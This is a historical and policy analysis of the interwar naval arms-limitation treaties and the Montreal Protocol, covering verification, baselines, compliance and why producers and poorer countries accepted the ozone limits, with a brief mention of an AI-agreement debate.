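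This was not enough for Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of Japan's Naval General Staff. According to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, Katō complained that Japan already had more than 80 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, so 60 percent would be a reduction. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi argued that refusing would start a naval race that Japan could not win. Katō was comparing the treaty with the current balance, while Hamaguchi was comparing it with what the United States could build without a treaty. Hamaguchi's comparison was the better measure of what Japan gave up under the treaty, but Katō's was easier to explain to the public.

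Hamaguchi won with the emperor's support. But in July 1930, Japan's Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed keeping the London treaty beyond 1936. In November, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound.

### Checking without inspectors

Like the Washington treaty, the London treaty had no inspectors and relied on each power to report its own ships. It extended this duty to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A government had to tell the others a ship's type, standard displacement, length, beam, draught and largest gun within a month of laying the keel, and again on completion. Rivals could compare these reports with what they learned from naval attachés and the press. According to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, American naval intelligence had more press clippings than it could use after the First World War.

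Ships were much easier to count than to weigh. A ship displaces its own weight in water, so anyone who knows its dimensions below the waterline can estimate its weight. But draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, is hard to judge from outside and varies with the load. Somogyi and Blanton estimate that a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent excess weight by reporting a false draught before the cheating became obvious.

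The worst known cases come close to that figure. According to Hoffman, Japan understated the displacement of some new cruisers by up to 3,000 tons, or 30 percent for a ship at the 10,000-ton limit. The Americans also bent the rules, listing the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each when the true figure was about 36,000. Their excuse was a clause that let existing ships gain 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack.

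The extra weight gave Japan's cruisers room for more armour, fuel or weapons, but it did not give Japan more ships. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra weight decided any battle in the Second World War. He attributes Japan's early victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons. The giant battleship *Yamato*, which people often cite as a violation, was legal. Japan began designing the class in 1934 but did not lay the first keel until 1937, after the limits had lapsed.

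### Japan gives notice

In 1928 a Japanese navy committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburō judged the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous". Japan was much weaker industrially than the United States and Britain, so the committee thought it useful to hold them to a fixed ratio. It also didn't expect a quarrel with the United States serious enough to cause a war, because it believed Americans were becoming more sympathetic to Japanese policy in China.

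That forecast failed in 1931, when Japan's army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan then left the League of Nations. Katō had long argued that Washington wanted to limit the Japanese fleet so that the United States could dominate China, and the breach over Manchuria made his view more persuasive. Ōsumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, pushed out senior officers who had supported the treaties. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) traces the opposition back through the 1920s, above all to the Naval General Staff.

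Japan now demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three large navies, but the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan's ambassador, Saitō Hiroshi, delivered formal notice in Washington. He explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to abolish the ratio system and had invited the other powers to give notice jointly, which none would do. He denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) called the accompanying declaration "disingenuous to the point of hypocrisy" but observed that people had long expected the move. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, accepted in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew.

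Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that withdrawing made sense for the navy, whose job was to object to limits that endangered national security. He blames Japan's political system for letting the navy override diplomatic considerations.

The treaty had also lost some of its appeal elsewhere. Politicians in the 1920s saw a battleship holiday as a way to cut taxes. By the mid-1930s many believed that government spending, even on warships, would revive the economy, and President Franklin Roosevelt paid for new ships in 1933 with recovery funds. Under the acceptance test, avoiding the expense of a race no longer looked like much of a benefit. Japanese delegates walked out of a last conference in London on 15 January 1936.

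### Did the treaty favour the country that left?

*AI Dialogue with China* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses this history to argue against any formal AI agreement between the United States and China. It claims that Japan left the treaty in 1934 and began building without restriction, while the other navies had reorganised around limits that Japan no longer recognised. On this account, the treaty only redirected the competition in favour of the country willing to leave.

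Under the terms printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, one country's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone after two years. Japan therefore remained bound until the end of 1936, and the others became free on the same day. The limits had by then been in force for more than thirteen years. Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty in 1936 that allowed for Japan's absence. According to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, its limit on battleship guns would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of the 1922 treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937.

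The treaties also did little to hold back the United States. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorised only one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. In 1934, before Japan gave notice, Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan did.

Estimates of how the fleets would have compared without the treaty differ widely. Hoffman thinks Japan would have had 55 percent of American capital ship strength, slightly less than the treaty gave it. Buckley cites an estimate of 90 percent by 1928 if all three powers had finished their programmes. Much of the difference depends on whether Japan could have paid for its fleet. Somogyi and Blanton put Japan's economy at only 18 percent of the size of America's, which makes it hard to believe that Japan could have sustained 90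 percent for long. But the United States would have pulled ahead only if Congress had chosen to fund more ships, and Congress showed little sign of wanting to in the 1920s.

R Street's argument works better for Britain. The long building holiday badly damaged the private yards that built British battleships, as Admiral Beatty had warned in 1921, and this made it harder to rearm quickly. Goldstein and Maurer think the treaties slowed rearmament in Britain and the United States during the 1930s. Maurer calls the attempt to prolong the system a serious blunder, because the two governments should have treated its collapse as an alarm. Hoffman disagrees, arguing that thrift and pacifism would have kept both navies just as small without the treaties. The American record supports him, but the British evidence is more mixed.

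Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that historians generally agree that the limits reduced defence spending and improved relations for a time, but did not stop navies from competing in design and tactics. They also agree that the limits depended on political conditions that had turned hostile by the 1930s. Dingman spreads the blame for the collapse more widely than Asada does. He faults Japan's admirals, but also American and British leaders who no longer thought the system essential and sent less senior delegates to the last conference.

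People who had lived through the Pacific war were more divided. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison condemned the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless, while many Japanese came to see the treaty years as a time when their country had prospered and might have avoided war. Morison's criticism holds only if Congress would have paid to fortify those islands, but it provided almost no money even to fortify Hawaii, where the treaty allowed it.

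## How did the Montreal Protocol freeze and then cut chemical production?

The naval treaties limited a few dozen large ships, but the Montreal Protocol had to limit gases that factories around the world put into refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. Each country therefore adds up how much new gas it supplies in a year and keeps the total under a ceiling that later falls. Richer countries froze CFCs in 1989, and developing countries did so in 1999.

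### The control formula

A tonne of one gas can destroy much more ozone than a tonne of another. The treaty therefore gives each gas an ozone-depleting potential, its estimated effect per tonne compared with CFC-11, a common CFC. *Annex A*, from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that runs the protocol), lists CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 1.0 and CFC-113 at 0.8. Halons, which are used to put out fires, score between 3 and 10.

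A country multiplies its tonnes of each gas by the gas's score and adds up the results. It does this separately for CFCs and halons, and for production, imports and exports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 3* then defines

consumption = production + imports − exports.

Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports 3,000 tonnes of CFC-11. Its production is 10,000 + (0.8 × 5,000) = 14,000 weighted tonnes, and its consumption is 14,000 + 1,000 − 3,000 = 12,000. Only the weighted total counts, so the country could replace four tonnes of CFC-11 with five tonnes of CFC-113 and stay at the same level, but it couldn't make such a swap between CFCs and halons.

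The protocol limits production and consumption separately. A limit on consumption alone would let chemical companies make unlimited amounts for export, while a limit on production alone would let countries without factories import as much as they wanted.

"Consumption" here means new supply. Refilling an old refrigerator with recycled gas doesn't count toward the total, and neither do leaks from the refrigerator. Companies can also still make the listed gases as feedstock, a raw material for other chemicals. Feedstock production has grown since 2015 and reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

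### From a freeze to zero

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* reproduces the 1987 treaty's original limits. Later decisions made them much stricter for richer countries, as follows.

| | 1987 text | Final schedule |
|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze at 1986 level | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| First CFC cut | To 80% from July 1993 | To 25% from January 1994 |
| Last CFC cut | To 50% from July 1998 | To zero from January 1996 |
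| Halons | Freeze at 1986 level from 1992 | Freeze from 1992, zero from January 1994 |

Negotiators chose 1986 as the baseline after that year had ended, so nobody could raise output to get a higher limit. They made one exception for factories under construction. A richer country could add the output of such a factory to its 1986 figure if its national legislation had provided for the factory before 1987 and builders finished it by the end of 1990. The country's consumption also could not exceed 0.5 kilograms per person.

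The 50 percent cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the voting countries, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided to stop it, so a few large users could not block it by withholding their votes.

The treaty also gave governments two ways to tighten controls. An adjustment changes the timetable for a gas that the protocol already covers. Under the 1987 rules, governments first had to seek consensus. If they failed to reach it, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption could approve the adjustment. The decision bound every member about six months later, even those that had voted against it. An amendment, which can add new gases, binds only the countries that ratify it.

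The parties used adjustments to turn the CFC and halon limits into phase-outs. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production in richer countries by 2000. They also planned a 1992 review to speed up the timetable, according to the London text reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty compendium. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the end date up to 1996. Halons went from a freeze to a complete phase-out in 1994, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential.

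### Extra time for developing countries

The protocol gave a grace period to some developing countries, called Article 5 countries. To qualify, a country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per head, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, when it joined or at some point before 1999. It could then delay its limits by ten years to meet its "basic domestic needs", so the delay was not meant for building an export industry. During the delay, its consumption still had to stay within 0.3 kilograms per head.

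The 1987 text let developing countries follow the 1987 timetable ten years late, so they would have ended at half their baseline in 2008. After a review in the 1990s, the ten-year delay applied to the London timetable instead, which ended in 2000, so developing countries had until 2010. Richer countries had by then moved their own deadline to 1996, so developing countries had fourteen years longer to complete the final step.

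A hypothetical country of 40 million people that consumed 7,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1995, 8,000 in 1996 and 9,000 in 1997 would have averaged 8,000 tonnes a year. The alternative baseline, 0.3 kilograms per person, would be 12,000 tonnes. The treaty uses the lower figure, so the country's baseline would be 8,000 tonnes.

| Period | Allowed CFC consumption, tonnes a year | Share of baseline |
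|---|---|---|
| Until June 1999 | 12,000 (the limit per head, which also covers halons) | – |
| July 1999 to 2004 | 8,000 | 100% |
| 2005 and 2006 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 2007, 2008 and 2009 | 1,200 | 15% |
| From 2010 | 0 | 0% |

A freeze at a past average forces a cut on any country whose consumption is still growing. If such a country's consumption kept growing by 1,000 tonnes a year and reached 11,000 tonnes by 1999, the freeze would force it to cut by more than a quarter.

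The example also shows how much a country could gain by inflating its future baseline. If the country imported another 3,000 tonnes in 1997, its average would rise to 9,000. It could then consume an extra 1,000 tonnes a year during the freeze, 500 a year during the next step and 150 a year during the last. The extra consumption would total 6,950 tonnes, more than twice the additional imports. Importers could also store the extra gas and sell it later.

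Many developing countries made no CFCs and needed foreign suppliers, so the treaty let producers elsewhere exceed their own limits to supply them. In 1987 the allowance was 10 percent of a producer's 1986 output, due to rise to 15 percent when the limit fell to half. Richer countries otherwise had to stop production from 1996, but each could still make as much for developing countries as it had on average in 1995 to 1997. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A* reduces that allowance to 80 percent in 2003, 50 percent in 2005, 15 percent in 2007 and zero in 2010. Without the allowance, poorer countries might have had no one to buy CFCs from, even though they could legally use them, or might have had a reason to build their own CFC plants.

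### The Kigali Amendment

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, or with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. The parties later brought HCFCs under the protocol. Developing countries froze HCFCs in 2013 at their average level for 2009 and 2010. They must reach zero in 2030, apart from small amounts allowed until 2040, mostly for servicing old equipment.

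HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, partly because the protocol was phasing out the alternatives. That October, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to limit HFCs too. The Kigali Amendment, the newest freeze of this kind, keeps the old formula but weights each gas by its warming effect, so countries report in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

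The amendment splits developing countries into two groups. Group 2 consists of ten hot countries: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman). All the others are in Group 1. The developing countries' terms come from the current Article 5. *Kigali Amendment*, an industry summary, lists the three baseline formulas side by side.

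| | Richer countries | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC consumption in | 2011–13 | 2020–22 | 2024–26 |
| Plus this share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Final limit, as share of baseline | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

(Russia and four other former Soviet states have slightly different terms from the rest of the richer countries.)

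The HCFC share allows for companies that have yet to switch from HCFCs and may need HFCs for a while, but it also makes the freeze quite loose. If a Group 1 country's HFC consumption averaged 10 million tonnes in 2020 to 2022 and its HCFC baseline was 8 million, its limit from 2024 is 10 + (0.65 × 8) = 15.2 million tonnes, about half above its 2020 to 2022 average. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, complains that 82 percent of the national HFC plans so far allow consumption to keep growing until at least 2029.

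Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, the parties can consider delaying Group 2's 2028 freeze by two years if demand grows quickly enough. The decision also allows 34 very hot countries an exemption for certain air conditioners where no suitable alternative exists.

### Did countries raise their baselines?

When the parties approved these formulas in 2016, the baseline years for developing countries were again all in the future, and this time the baseline had no per-person cap.

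The fund that helps developing countries pay for conversions does not cover capacity added after 1 January 2020 in Group 1 countries or after 1 January 2024 in Group 2 countries. A factory built during the baseline years could raise its country's limit, but the country would have to pay to convert it, which weakens the incentive to build new factories. The rule does much less to discourage importers from stockpiling gas.

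HFC production and consumption in developing countries peaked in 2022, the last baseline year for Group 1, and fell in 2023, a year before the freeze. A July 2026 draft of the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) calls this early fall "a significant achievement". But the same pattern would appear if importers had bought extra gas while purchases still raised the baseline, then used up their stocks. Some of the 2022 peak may also be recovery from the pandemic, which depressed trade in 2020 and 2021. National totals aren't detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

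The United Arab Emirates is a more suspicious case. EIA (2026) reports that it consumed HFCs equivalent to 149 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, the first baseline year for Group 2. That was more than any other developing country except China, and over 20 percent more than India and Brazil combined. Its HCFC baseline had been only the eighth highest in the developing world. A hot climate and a building boom may explain some of this, and nobody has shown that the government or its importers were aiming for a higher baseline. If consumption stayed that high through 2026, the country would start its freeze with a very large allowance. The Secretariat cannot calculate the Group 2 baselines until 2027.

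Countries can also ask to change a baseline later by correcting old data. The Implementation Committee, the ten-country body that reviews compliance, considered several such requests in July 2026. Mali wanted an increase of 273.5 percent but supported it only with signed declarations from importers, so the committee asked for more evidence. Even with the higher baseline, Mali's 2024 consumption would have been about 19 percent over the limit. Armenia had sought a 56 percent increase at four earlier meetings and failed each time to document it. Belize asked for a cut of 67 percent because it had converted units incorrectly, and the committee backed the change. These countries use little gas and may well have kept poor records, but the committee is right to ask for invoices when a correction would also excuse a breach.

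### Compliance in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 members had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) says that almost all members have met their first targets and that worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. All but one of the richer countries have met their targets, including the 40 percent cut due in 2024.

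The largest users are well within their limits. The European Union's consumption in 2024 was 60 percent below its ceiling, according to the trade publication Refindustry. China says that since joining in 2021 it has produced 1.185 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent less than its targets allowed and used 0.759 billion tonnes less (邹 and 高, 2026, *中国超额完成《基加利修正案》阶段履约目标*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua). This margin could mean that China held back or, equally, that the limit was too high to matter. The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of it, because the baseline formula builds in so much room.

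Most of the overshoots are in small economies. EIA (2025) counted 14 developing countries above their HFC baselines, out of 122 with data. Some of those figures were for 2023, before the freeze applied, so not all of them were violations. The Implementation Committee's cases included these:

| HFC consumption in 2024, tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Reported | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 1,773,126 | 399,935 |
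| Cabo Verde | 108,546 | 38,791 |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 45,975 | 25,280 |

Saint Vincent was back under its limit in 2025 after restricting imports, which made it hard for technicians to get enough gas for repairs. It then raised its import quota for 2026 and now plans to comply by 2027. Zambia only appeared to breach its limit because officials had mistakenly counted both refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients.

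The committee usually asks an offender for an explanation and a plan. In 2025 the parties imposed the protocol's first real penalty, suspending HCFC trade between North Korea and every other member after North Korea repeatedly exceeded its agreed limits. North Korea replied that its plan had depended on foreign assistance, which UN sanctions blocked. The penalty probably changed little in practice, since no member had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

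### How the atmosphere exposed illegal CFC-11

All of these compliance figures come from governments. The Secretariat can compare one country's trade reports with another's, and for 2024 exporters named the destination of 99 percent of what they shipped. This check misses gas that a company secretly makes and sells within one country. The committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it, and a Secretariat official said in 2026 that, as far as he knew, it had never done so.

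CFC-11 lasts for decades in the air and spreads around the world, so scientists can independently check countries' production reports by measuring its concentration, which should fall at a roughly known rate if nobody is making more. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could have accounted for up to half of the apparent rise. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which indicated a new source in the north.

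The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam makers in China, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. It was cheap and worked well for blowing the bubbles in polyurethane insulation. The Montreal Protocol had required China to phase out the chemical completely by 2010.

Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated how much was coming from China using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded a spike when the wind blew from a source, and the researchers used computer models of the weather to trace the air back. In 2019 they reported, also in *Nature*, that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers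 could not identify the source of the rest, partly because many regions have no stations nearby.

Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, closed illegal workshops and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen to their level before 2013, and global emissions had dropped by about a quarter in one year. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, had fallen a year or two earlier, which suggests that producers stopped first and foam makers then ran out of CFC-11. But much of the illegal gas is still in the foam and will leak out for decades.

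The protocol's reporting system did not catch this violation, and scientists took about five years to publish the evidence. They could locate the source only because two stations happened to be downwind. Atmospheric monitoring can also reveal a discrepancy without identifying who is responsible. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in HCFC factories. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on arrangements for countries that might host new monitoring stations. The protocol's fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects.

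## Why did chemical producers and poorer countries accept the ozone limits?

Under the Montreal Protocol, chemical companies gave up a product worth about a billion dollars a year, and poorer countries gave up a cheap gas that richer ones had used for decades. The largest producer accepted this because it expected to sell more expensive substitutes and faced limits at home even if no other country signed. Most poorer countries refused to join until richer ones agreed to pay for the switch, and the treaty's ban on trade with non-members made staying out costly.

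### DuPont changes sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont, an American chemical company, owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but until then it fought restrictions. Its spokesmen warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

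DuPont lost the first fight over CFCs, which was about spray cans. Consumer goods companies switched to cheaper propellants, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, while most of Europe kept using them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) reports that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market as a result. They were also left with too many factories, and CFC prices barely changed in real terms for more than a decade. By 1986 CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so the company had much less to lose from limits than its market share suggests.

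In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran the standard atmospheric models using the current growth in CFC production. Nearly every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. Senior managers accepted their advice that the world should freeze production, and in September the company publicly backed international limits. It still opposed immediate cuts and wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. In March 1988, soon after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

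DuPont said that it had simply followed the science, and one official told Congress that nobody had discussed money during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made the real decision in 1986, largely for commercial reasons. The two main CFCs were commodities with thin profit margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and making them required sophisticated plants that few rivals could build. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. This explanation fits the timing of the 1986 decision better than DuPont's own, because scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole that year.

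DuPont also stood to do better under a treaty that bound European producers than under American limits alone. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs and won a settlement that forced the agency to reach a decision. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* explains that without a treaty, American companies would have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. State Department officials gave the same warning inside the government.

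European companies suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries resisted the science even after governments had signed the protocol (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). The European industry eventually accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for some growth. DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage.

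### What the substitutes lacked

Chemists knew roughly where to look for substitutes. A CFC contains chlorine, fluorine and carbon, and replacing some or all of the chlorine with hydrogen gives a molecule that behaves similarly but damages ozone less. Some of these molecules appeared in patents in the 1930s. DuPont had identified several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s when new regulation looked unlikely.

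Two of the candidate substitutes, HCFC-22 and HCFC-142b, were already in production in 1987. HCFC-22 soon replaced CFCs in some foam packaging, but HCFC-142b behaved too differently from CFCs to work in existing refrigeration equipment. HFC-134a looked better for refrigerators and car air conditioners, but the industry had no commercial experience with it. Producers still had to test its toxicity, find a cheap way to make it in bulk and work out how to adapt customers' machines. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by Congress's auditors, shows that in November 1988 the EPA was still arranging for producers to share their safety tests on the leading substitutes.

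Companies could cut some of their CFC use without new chemicals, by fixing leaks, recycling old gas or selling pump sprays. In 1987 an EPA team of experts from five countries judged that recovering and reusing CFCs would be cheaper and faster than switching to new gases. The team estimated that the new gases would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. At the top of both ranges, replacing a kilogram of CFC would add $7 to the cost of a product. Most manufacturers could accept that, although owners of existing machines worried about having to scrap them.

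### Did the treaty create the substitutes?

People often attribute the Montreal Protocol's success to substitutes that were ready before the negotiations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun to switch. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty had pushed the industry to do what had seemed impossible two years earlier.

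In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Dugoua (2023) tested these claims by counting the patents and scientific articles that named any of 14 molecules experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She found 3,270 American patents and 1,926 articles in a large database of journals.

A rise after 1987 could just mean that chemists were patenting more of everything. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Leaving out some controls, her model is

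count = molecule's usual level + effect of the year + β × (1 for a substitute after 1987, otherwise 0).

The number β is the extra growth in patents or articles on substitutes compared with the other chemicals. In a second method, Dugoua grouped all 14 substitutes together and compared them with a weighted mix of pollutants that had matched their earlier history.

| Extra documents a year after 1987 | Patents | Articles |
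|---|---|---|
| Each substitute separately | 21 per molecule (almost 400% more) | 13 per molecule (over 500% more) |
| All 14 combined | 84 (about 135% more) | 49 (about 177% more) |

The combined figures are more reliable, because about 40 percent of the patents mention more than one molecule and the first method counts those patents more than once. Even so, patenting more than doubled. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before 1987 to about 30 a year by the end of the decade.

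Dugoua finds that patenting of substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, with no spike in the first months. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished substitutes, since they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty made them valuable. DuPont and its American rival Allied applied within weeks for some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented in this area after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before, although the experienced minority still produced most of the patents.

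The study cannot isolate the effect of the 1987 signing, because its estimates also include the effects of later amendments and the national laws that put them into force. Scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone hole within months of the signing, which would have led companies to expect regulation even without a treaty. But Dugoua rules out consumer pressure as the main cause of the rise in patents, because patents also rose sharply for substitutes that consumers never encountered. Her results are better evidence about the whole effort to control CFCs than about the first agreement alone.

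The two accounts of the protocol's success can be reconciled. The first cuts, which governments agreed to in 1987, were cheap because recycling and simple replacements were enough to achieve them. A complete phase-out required new chemicals, and governments did not agree to it until 1990.

Earlier theorists, notably the economist Scott Barrett, predicted that large environmental treaties form only when compliance is cheap, and so achieve little that countries would not have done anyway. Dugoua responds that an early, modest limit can make later limits cheaper. Suppose each half of a cut brings $10 billion in benefits, but the first half costs $4 billion and the second costs $20 billion. Governments will agree only to the first half. But if the research companies do to comply with it lowers the cost of the second half to $8 billion, governments will agree to that as well.

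Substitutes were less profitable than DuPont had hoped. CFC-113, which electronics firms used to clean circuit boards, was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, but many of those firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs too. Andersen and colleagues report that by 2017 only about 15 percent of the uses that once relied on ozone-depleting gases had moved to other fluorine-based chemicals. DuPont had supported the treaty because it expected to profit from substitutes, without knowing how large that market would be.

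### What the limits would cost, and what they did cost

In early 1987 President Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed about how strict the ozone limits should be. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who opposed any cut beyond 20 percent. In May the Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, compared the costs and benefits. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987) estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer in the United States. This benefit would be worth $1,328 billion, about 100 times the cost of at most $13 billion. A further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, with a much smaller return for each dollar spent.

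Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. Within a week he had overruled Hodel and approved the deeper cut. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that published the declassified memo, wrote that the economists' analysis must have played a major role. Benedick gave more credit to Secretary of State George Shultz. Doctors had also twice removed skin cancer from Reagan, which may have made the estimates more persuasive.

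The EPA did its own analysis. A draft from December 1987, three months before the Senate approved the treaty, found that the benefits far outweighed the costs under virtually all the assumptions it examined. The final version, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), came out in August, four months after Reagan ratified the treaty, and gave these figures for the United States:

| Through 2075, billions of 1985 dollars | Cost | Benefit |
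|---|---|---|
| Freeze on CFCs only | 7 | 3,314 |
| Limits like those agreed in Montreal | 21 | 3,575 |
| The same limits, but only in the United States | 21 | 1,373 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths, which the EPA valued at $3 million each. It discounted future benefits at only 2 percent a year, and it assumed that without limits CFC use would grow until 2050 and destroy half the ozone layer by the end of the century. Such a long forecast is open to question, but the EPA's highest cost estimate for any option was $65 billion, so the benefits would have to be overstated by a factor of more than 50 for the costs to exceed them.

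By these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent even if no other country had cut CFCs. This supports Barrett's view that the treaty was cheap for its main sponsor. But other countries' participation more than doubled the American benefit at no extra American cost, so the United States had a strong reason to get them to join.

The limits could also raise CFC producers' profits. The EPA expected scarcity to raise prices, and estimated that buyers would pay an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. If the government gave production quotas to the existing producers, they would receive that money. The EPA did not count this transfer as a cost, but warned that the extra profit could tempt producers to delay substitutes.

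The actual cost is harder to establish. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, used market prices to check forecasts of marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit. Forecasts from May 1986 were much too high for the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988 appear to have been too low.

CFCs are therefore not a clear example of regulators exaggerating costs, as they are commonly said to do. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that advance estimates of total cost were too high for 12 of 25 environmental and safety rules and too low for only 6.

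Marginal costs do not show the total cost, and the EPA's $21 billion estimate covers only the original 50 percent cut, which governments later replaced with a full phase-out. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, forecast that the phase-out would cost American users of refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade. Because it came from an opponent, that forecast may well be too high. But even if the total cost were ten times the EPA's estimate, the benefits in the table would still be 17 times the cost.

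### Agreement before proof

Governments signed the protocol before scientists had shown what was causing the ozone hole.

| Date | Scientific evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs could destroy ozone | The United States bans most CFC sprays in 1978 |
| 1982–83 | The US National Academy of Sciences lowers its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4% | Pressure for further limits fades |
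| May 1985 | British scientists report a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica | Formal negotiations open in December 1986 |
| September 1987 | Scientists still disagree about the cause | 24 countries and the European Economic Community sign |
| October 1987 | Aircraft measurements strongly link chlorine to the hole | |
| March 1988 | A panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere too | DuPont announces its phase-out |
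| July 1989 | A UN assessment blames mainly man-made chemicals for the hole | Governments agree to a full phase-out in June 1990 |

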